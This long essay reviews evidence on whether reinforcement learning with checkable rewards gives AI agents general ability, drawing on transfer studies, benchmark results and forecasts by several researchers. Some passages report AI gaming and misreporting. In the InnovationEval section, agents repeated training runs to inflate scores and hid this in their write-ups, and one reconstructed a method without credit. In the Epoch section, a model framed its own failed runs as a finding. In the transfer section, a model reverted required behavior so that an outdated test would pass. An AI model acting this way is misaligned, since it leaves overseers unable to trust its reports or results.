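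In a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a decompression program but had no compressed files to test it on, so it wrote a compressor first. Nothing in the training set involved compressors or physics solvers of this kind, which supports the claim that the useful change was general. The trained model also took fewer steps, with a median of 98 per attempt on DeepSWE, compared with 150 for the original.

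The weak point is how the researchers chose the pairs. If they read only tasks that the trained model newly solved, its behavior will look better, and the examples will not show how often it still misses a requirement on other tasks. A model that passes 86 percent of the tests may also have done less than 86 percent of the work, since many tests may check the easy parts. The study cannot show that expert authorship caused the gains, because it has no comparison run on 1,700 cheaper tasks.

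### From office work to code

Surge's August study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, examines transfer between less similar tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open Alibaba model, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsing. None involved software engineering. Surge again supplied the tasks, each with a program that scored attempts on separate criteria. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

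| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 points |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 points |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 points |

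The gain on SWE-bench Pro is the most interesting because the model solved about 42 more tasks in a field the training didn't cover. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks. Toolathlon is the least independent test because Surge modeled its own collection on Toolathlon and reused some of the benchmark's tools.

This study also measured behavior on all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which avoids relying on hand-picked pairs. The trained model ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of its attempts, compared with 37.5 percent before training. Its average change added 112 lines of code, down from 416. One coding task required new behavior that an outdated test still forbade. The original model restored the old behavior to pass the test, while the trained model identified the test as out of date. A similar difference appeared in office work. The original model read back an incomplete catalogue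 of 44 books and declared it finished, while the trained model compared two views of the source data before continuing.

It is unclear which part of the training produced these habits. The model may have learned them from Kimi K2.6's 3,000 examples, but the study did not test the imitation stage separately. The reward also gave weak attempts up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several tools and finishing normally, so some of the improvement may come from the model giving up less often. That explains the rise in formal tests less well, because the reward had no component for them.

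More practice on the same tasks did not help. The training reward declined in a second pass through the 363 tasks, and performance fell further in a third. ACuRL's agent showed a similar pattern in Impress, finishing at 32.6 percent when trained on a fixed set of tasks and at 40.7 percent when given new tasks each round.

### Studies that found no transfer

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points in others. Outside the training subjects, individual models ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3, so the average is a poor guide to how any one model changed.

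In a more informative controlled experiment, they trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, in mathematics, code, or knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics also improved coding. Training on mathematics or code did not improve performance on the knowledge-based questions, and both copies lost accuracy overall outside their own subject. However, a small Llama model trained on mathematics gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions got worse at those questions, which suggests that the quality of the training data mattered as well as how much the training and test subjects differed.

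These results conflict with Surge's less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues tested mostly small models that answered one question at a time. Practicing algebra cannot teach a model what a contract clause means, but checking a result before submitting it is useful in both a spreadsheet and a codebase. An agent with tools has many chances to do this.

### Work without a clear check

Yin and colleagues studied whether training with strict checks also improves open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts came from mathematics, questions in many subjects, or ordinary chat. The reward came from either a check against a reference answer or a reward model.

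The first two scores in the table are for mathematics and coding. The last two measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's reply over one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
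| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and coding scores barely depended on the prompts or the reward. Even the copy trained on chat, without an answer key, did about as well as the others. The conversation scores differed widely. The copy trained with answer checks on mathematics scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through the prompts and only 29.9 after fifteen. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained with answer checks on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3. The copy trained with checks on many subjects leveled off less clearly, since it was still improving slowly when training ended.

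The early jump from 4.3 probably exaggerates how much training with a strict check improves conversation, because the untrained model often failed to stop and a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies hit the length limit. When Yin and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions, training with answer checks changed its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to between 25.0 and 27.2, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 45.9.

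The reward model and the judge model may favor the same kinds of replies, which would benefit the copies trained with the reward model. A second judge from a different company gave lower scores and smaller gaps but still put the chat-trained copy clearly ahead. The larger limitation is that all the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and wrote single replies without tools. The study does not establish that a large agent trained on checked tasks would level off in the same way at writing a report or planning a project. The results do suggest a practical remedy, which is to train with the answer check first and the reward model second. Among the 4-billion-parameter runs, this order produced the highest MATH500 score, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3.

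### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it never could before, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2 percent but a pass@256 of 99.4 percent. If training raises its pass@1 to 50 percent, the model becomes far more reliable, but its pass@256 hardly changes.

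Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to argue that RLVR helps a model make better use of reasoning paths already present in the base model, and that pretraining therefore limits what RLVR can achieve. They also found that training can narrow the range of problems a model solves, because it concentrates on the paths that have earned rewards and loses some rare ones.

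One reason to expect this is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore added help from a teacher model in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, had it imitate the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning on suitably hard problems. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 in mathematics rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The limit is therefore not fixed, but the new solutions in this experiment came at least partly from a teacher. Solver feedback on every move may have played a similar role in Yuan and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, where the model had solved no puzzles before training.

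Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that agents differ from models that answer in one step. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director and then use the name in a second search. More attempts with only one search each will not help. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the trained model solved 81 at least once and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five that the original never did, and missed one that the original solved. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate prepared solutions to the same 200 questions, solved 73.

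This is weak evidence that training gave the model new abilities. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22 percent of the time. Adding 100 questions that needed two separate searches makes the split ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. Even 64 failures do not prove that a model cannot answer a question, since a model with a very low pass rate can easily fail that often by chance. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already used and improved how it combined the information it retrieved, which seems more like a gain in reliability than a new ability.

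In long tasks, however, greater reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the task in about 0.08 percent of attempts and will probably fail 256 times in a row. If training raises the rate per step to 95 percent, the agent will finish 36 percent of the time, even though it hasn't learned to do any new step. Surge's coding results fit this explanation. The original Kimi model often built most of a feature and then missed a requirement. It solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, while the trained model solved five. With only one attempt per task, we can't tell whether the original model was incapable of solving those five, but a user who needs the work done on the first attempt would see the same improvement either way.

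## Whether these systems will be less general than humans

An agent can become more reliable at every task it practices and still be less general than a person, depending on what "general" means. It can mean *breadth*, which is competence across many domains, such as law, bookkeeping and programming. It can mean *quick learning*, which is picking up something new from little experience, as a new employee learns a company's expense system in a morning. It can also mean *judgment*, which is doing good work without any check on the result, as in deciding which of two products to cancel.

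A system can do better than people in one respect and worse in another. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet the same model did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, that it puzzled the company, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

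The answer also depends on which humans we compare these systems with. A language model that can draft a contract, translate Finnish and repair a database covers more fields than any one person, but matching the people who work in each of those fields is much harder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, which includes both breadth and quick learning. ARC Prize's games cannot measure judgment in the sense used here, because a program can tell when the player has completed a level.

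### Why the gaps might last

In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether somebody could specify the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy argues in the 2025 essay *Verifiability* that for systems that learn by optimization, the best predictor is whether somebody can verify the result. An agent must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Where these conditions hold, as in mathematics and code, Karpathy expects rapid progress, possibly beyond the best experts. He expects slower progress in creative work, strategic work, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Ability in those areas has to come from imitation, or from generalization that nobody can count on.

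Dubach recounts in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (2026) that models can be extremely good at code and mathematics and still answer incorrectly when someone asks whether to walk to a car wash 50 meters away. The distance is short enough to walk, but the person needs to drive because the car has to be there to be washed.

Wei's "verifier's law" leads to a similar forecast. Wei predicted in 2025 that, within a few years, AI would solve any solvable problem that met all his conditions. The conditions listed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* include fast and reliable checks, agreement on what a good solution is, and an easy way to rank solutions by quality. Much office work fails to meet the last two.

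Feedback on real work often falls short of these conditions. It can be slow, since a manager may need two years to learn whether a new hire was a good choice. It can also be private. A law firm's negotiations would make good training material, but the firm has promised its clients confidentiality. Physical work is hard to repeat, because nobody can reset a patient or a half-built house. Feedback can also be disputed, as when two experienced editors prefer different openings to the same article and no further data would settle the matter.

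Yu Su's 2025 essay *Computer Use* describes each application as a small world with its own names and rules. A GitHub issue is called a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello, and one shop requires a login before payment while another requires it afterward. People also rely on unwritten habits and preferences, and on tips from colleagues. Su doubts that one fixed model could hold all of this, and expects that an agent would have to keep learning on the job.

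Su estimated that many uses need a success rate of about 95 percent. At the time, agents scored 30 to 60 percent on benchmarks such as OSWorld. The larger CUA-Gym model has since reached 72.6 percent on the corrected version of OSWorld. That is a large improvement, but a user who delegates ten tasks a day would still have to find and fix two or three failures.

An automatic check also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it. Keles, a programmer whose earlier post on verification Wei recommends, points out that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system. An agent trained on one person's tests learns to meet the requirements that person thought of.

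Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers choose training environments with public evaluations in mind, which would make models look better on tests than in use.

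This argument is about how quickly a model learns, and it would apply even if every domain had a perfect grader. If Sutskever is right, adding environments gives a model more skills without making the next skill any easier to learn. The student comparison illustrates the claim but does not measure it, and it is hard to compare models with people fairly. A person who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent at least 16 years learning how objects move.

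### The debate over environments

Researchers debated whether training tasks could produce general ability long before the term RLVR existed. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) assumes a neural network large enough to be generally intelligent with the right weights. Under the *easy paths hypothesis*, training in many different environments would lead to such weights. Under the *hard paths hypothesis*, few environments would lead to them, and most would produce only narrow skills.

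Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers once thought that chess, Go and StarCraft required general intelligence, but training on each game produced a system good only at that game. Training rewards a model for its performance on the training tasks, and a developer has no direct way to reward good performance on other tasks. Even a wide mix of training tasks would cover only a small part of what people do.

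Nobody designed the environment in which humans evolved general intelligence. Ngo argues that this doesn't show such environments are likely to produce it, because beings who can ask the question will always find that their own environment was sufficient, however unlikely that was. He instead imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without increasing the energy they need, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most would never do advanced mathematics, because they live alone, have no use for language or cannot handle complex tools.

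One commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* objected that nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved Atari games. Ngo replied that this does not settle whether better environments would lead further, and asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

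Another reply pointed to GPT-3, which had shown considerable generality after training only to predict text. Ngo agreed this was evidence that the environment mattered less than the essay had assumed. A third commenter argued that GPT-3 lacked the right architecture, and that a better learning algorithm could become generally intelligent from the same text. This commenter also noted that evolution had to produce speakers and listeners together, whereas an AI can start from language people already wrote. Ngo accepted that point and edited the essay, but still doubted that text prediction alone would produce reasoning.

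Later events support parts of both positions. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same general architecture as GPT-3, the transformer, and learned to produce long, self-correcting reasoning by training on checkable problems. This supports Ngo's view that the training task matters and counts against the claim that reasoning needed a new architecture. But the task was an ordinary collection of problems with answers, far simpler than the multi-agent worlds and realistic simulations that Ngo thought might be necessary. Reasoning seems easier to develop than Ngo feared once a model has gained language and knowledge from pretraining. The comparison with chess is also weaker for these models, because the best-known game systems learned only their games.

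### Why the gaps might close

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), expect reinforcement learning to repeat the history of language models. Before GPT-3, developers trained a separate version of a model for each task, whereas GPT-3 could handle many tasks given a few examples in its prompt. The founders agree that agents trained on a few narrow environments generalize poorly, but they attribute this to the small amount and variety of training. They predict that training on thousands of varied environments would produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

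Barnett and colleagues start their estimate of how much training this would take from DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about 600,000 mathematics problems and about 6 × 10²³ calculations. At five minutes per problem, a person would need roughly six years without a break to work through them. A training run 1,000 times as large would be comparable with the pretraining of a leading model. If the developer repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did, it would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which Barnett and colleagues round up to the nearest order of magnitude, 10,000 years.

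For comparison, the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe would amount to about 92 years of continuous work if each took a programmer one hour. Nearly all of them are changes to existing code, so the collection is much less varied than its size suggests. Public collections are therefore far too small and too uniform to test the prediction.

To get that many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which an agent receives a detailed specification and must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Software is abundant, and the original program defines the correct behavior. They expect agents to learn to read instructions closely, recover from mistakes and persist for weeks. *RECREATIONWORLD* later applied much the same idea to whole applications.

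Barnett and colleagues do not expect replication training to automate all work. They think agents trained this way would still fall short of people's open-ended abilities and might be poor at high-level management or at planning outside software. Their view is therefore close to Karpathy's on work where automatic checks are weakest.

Pretraining gives a separate reason to expect broad competence. A model trained on millions of pages about law and medicine does not need a reward for every legal or medical fact. It may only need practice on tasks with good checks to learn to apply that knowledge carefully, by planning, testing and detecting its own mistakes. Surge's office-to-code experiment fits this account, although Hu and colleagues found no such benefit for knowledge-based questions.

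Model judges can extend checkable feedback to reports and designs, which broadens the range of tasks agents can be trained on. They help less with teaching agents good judgment, because the developer has to trust the model judge when people disagree or cannot tell what is good.

If agents can also build their own environments, the supply of tasks could grow as the agents improve. In an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt questions whether this would cause a sudden jump. He expects a gradual effect because AIs would first help people build mediocre environments, and he sees no reason to assume a threshold. In September 2025 he guessed that AIs might need about three more years before they could build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. CUA-Gym and SWE-Universe show that, within months of that guess, agents could build very large numbers of environments. Liu and colleagues'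 audit of similar collections showed that such environments are not necessarily of high quality.

Greenblatt also doubts the broader claim that good environments will produce a leap once companies buy enough of them. Better environments had probably driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so extrapolating that progress already accounts for further improvements in them. Each advance looks large enough to insiders to break the trend, but the trend is made up of such advances. Greenblatt counts only about two real breaks in 20 years, the arrival of large-scale deep learning and perhaps generative pretraining. One commenter replied that companies take about two years to turn a new idea into a leading model, so reinforcement learning might not start to work well until 2026 or 2027.

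This argument is about the speed of progress, and it is compatible with large gains. Greenblatt noted that, by simple extrapolation, AI would by about September 2028 complete half of all self-contained, easily verified tasks that take a professional a month. He expected AI's usefulness in real work to lag behind such results.

### Mathematics

By the end of 2026, results in mathematics and theoretical computer science had borne out much of Wei's and Karpathy's forecast. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model found with no human input. OpenAI also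 released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. For at least some very hard problems, AI now matches or surpasses expert mathematicians at proving clearly stated results.

It is less clear how far this supports a claim of generality. Wei points out that someone working on an unsolved problem cares about that one answer, so a method that works on nothing else is still a success. A proof checker is also about as good a grader as exists. But nobody can automatically score a half-formed idea for a proof, and an AI that finds a long, original proof has had to choose between many such ideas. So training with a check at the end can evidently teach some judgment about the earlier steps. None of this tests whether a model can pick the questions that mathematicians ought to care about.

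### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests quick learning more directly. The player enters a game without instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, leading models scored less than 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores rose very quickly after that, but they depend on how the test handles a model's memory. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. An alternative harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

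| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 percent on the standard harness.

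The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The harness contains no knowledge of the games, and GPT-6 Astra solves most of the test even with the standard one. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves is also closer to how people play, since human players remember their earlier thoughts. But the 37-point difference between the harnesses does mean that the ability to learn depends on both the model and its memory system. The memory system also explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's strange profile. Turning on the same two features tripled Sol's score and let it solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

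GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state. By ARC Prize's efficiency measure, the model now learns these games faster than a typical person. That measure counts actions but not the thinking between them, which cost about $19,000 for the 99.9 percent result.

Agents built on open models can have this ability too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent, whose weights were not trained on the test games, tries short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that it can read later.

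EBR-bench gives similar evidence from a longer game. It tests whether a model learns from experience by having it play the complicated board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign of such learning. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten playthroughs, almost as much as people did.

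These results count against the strongest reading of Sutskever's remarks, which is that models trained in the current way cannot learn quickly. But games have fixed rules and clear outcomes, and ten playthroughs are short compared with months in a job. Success at one level of difficulty may also be a poor predictor of success at the next. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) reports that leading models win the card game more than 90 percent of the time at the easiest setting and at most 20 percent of the time at the hardest.

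Improvements developed on some games also do not reliably help with others. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) covers a study in which language models rewrote the harness for ARC-AGI-3 agents. The agents did better on the games used for development. On other games they gained an average of 2.80 points, but the 95 percent interval ranged from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35.

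Workplaces change, unlike a fixed game. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages, then repeats tasks from earlier stages. Leading agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved, although their weights had not changed. The largest decline, 34.7 percent, came when the number of helper agents grew. A crowded menu might also distract a person, but it would seldom reduce their performance by a third.

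### Mergeable code, research and office work

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written code on whether a project's maintainers would merge it, which the tests in most coding tasks cannot establish. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent, in Anthropic's November comparison, published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had scored 91.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to grade code. The 43-point difference is consistent with the view that agents are weaker on the qualities tests leave out, but it does not measure the value of judgment, because the tasks differ in difficulty and SWE-bench's answers have leaked.

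That gap may narrow. Cognition grades mergeability, which turns part of a maintainer's judgment into a score, and any developer can do the same for training. The gap will then be limited to the things maintainers care about that the grader misses.

Research is a more difficult test of generality. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a method for training language models after pretraining. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen that paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU computing, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

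Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only legitimate changes, the figure fell to 15 percent. Most of Sol's method also seemed to come from earlier work.

The agents also presented their results misleadingly. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not mention them.

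The SDPO paper was probably in the pretraining data of newer models, so the experiment tested their ability to implement the method more than their ability to invent it. They still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the text of the paper.

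The agents had a clear number to improve, so lack of a check cannot explain this failure. Karpathy's condition that an agent can make many attempts explains more. Each experiment takes hours of expensive computing, so choosing the next one well matters more than trying everything. However, SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is one published success, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. The result shows that these models could not reliably do this kind of project, but not how they compare with an average researcher.

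Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested more ordinary work at the same organization, including graphic design and research planning. They scored the results against the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every result if a human colleague had submitted it.

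The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart, while a designer produced a simple one. GPT-6 Astra's mistake was one of judgment, and Fable 5.1's suggests that a model that learns games quickly will not necessarily learn a house style.

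Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing solved tasks lowers a test's average score, so the score could stay steady even as systems improve.

### Why scores do not reveal their cause

Even a clear gap, or its disappearance, is not enough to establish whether training with automatic checks was responsible. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points with a different harness and no further training. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. Its InnovationEval result probably came mostly from memory. Frieder attributes the competition results to many choices in design, inference and training, not to any single one.

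Between two releases, developers may change the pretraining data, model size and training tasks all at once. They can also build puzzle games that resemble a new benchmark. If the score then rises, the model could have become a better learner in general or could have practiced something similar, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Differences in investment could also explain why AI systems do better in domains that are easier to check. As Dubach recounts, Karpathy says that domains with good checks attract more training environments. Companies may also prefer coding because customers pay for it and their own engineers need it. A weak result in graphic design could therefore mean that nobody can supply the necessary feedback, or that companies have invested too little in it. If the cause is underinvestment, the gap might close as soon as a developer decides that design is worth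 the money.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different mixes of checked tasks, then test them under the same conditions on work chosen after training. Among experiments on large models, Surge's transfer experiments come closest to this, but they only compare one model before and after training and do not vary the number of environments.

### What each side predicts

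Karpathy, Wei and Mechanize's founders name only some of the domains in the table. The other entries follow from their arguments.

| Domain | If ability follows checking | If varied training produces general skill | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving stated theorems | AI passes the best experts | The same | AI has proved major results |
| Software built to an exact specification | Rapid progress | Agents finish whole projects | Best copies passed every programmatic test for 2.8% of applications in *RECREATIONWORLD* |
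| Code that maintainers would merge | Lags behind code that passes tests | Catches up as tasks become longer and more varied | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 |
| A company's own unfamiliar software | Needs practice in that software | A few attempts are enough | Near-human learning in some games, losses when tools change |
| New research methods | Slow where experiments are expensive | Improves with practice on other long projects | At most 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjustment |
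| Management and strategy | Lags for a long time | Doubtful without a further advance | Weak results on open-ended office tasks |

The two sides nearly agree on the first and last rows and disagree most about a company's own software. Mechanize's prediction would fail if agents trained on thousands of varied environments still needed hundreds of scored attempts for each new accounting system. Karpathy's prediction would look too pessimistic if such agents became good at planning and design without anyone rewarding those skills. Physical work probably comes later on either view. Su expects AI to reach human-level competence on computers long before robots reach it in physical work, because software needs no new hardware and developers can repeat an attempt without wearing out a machine.
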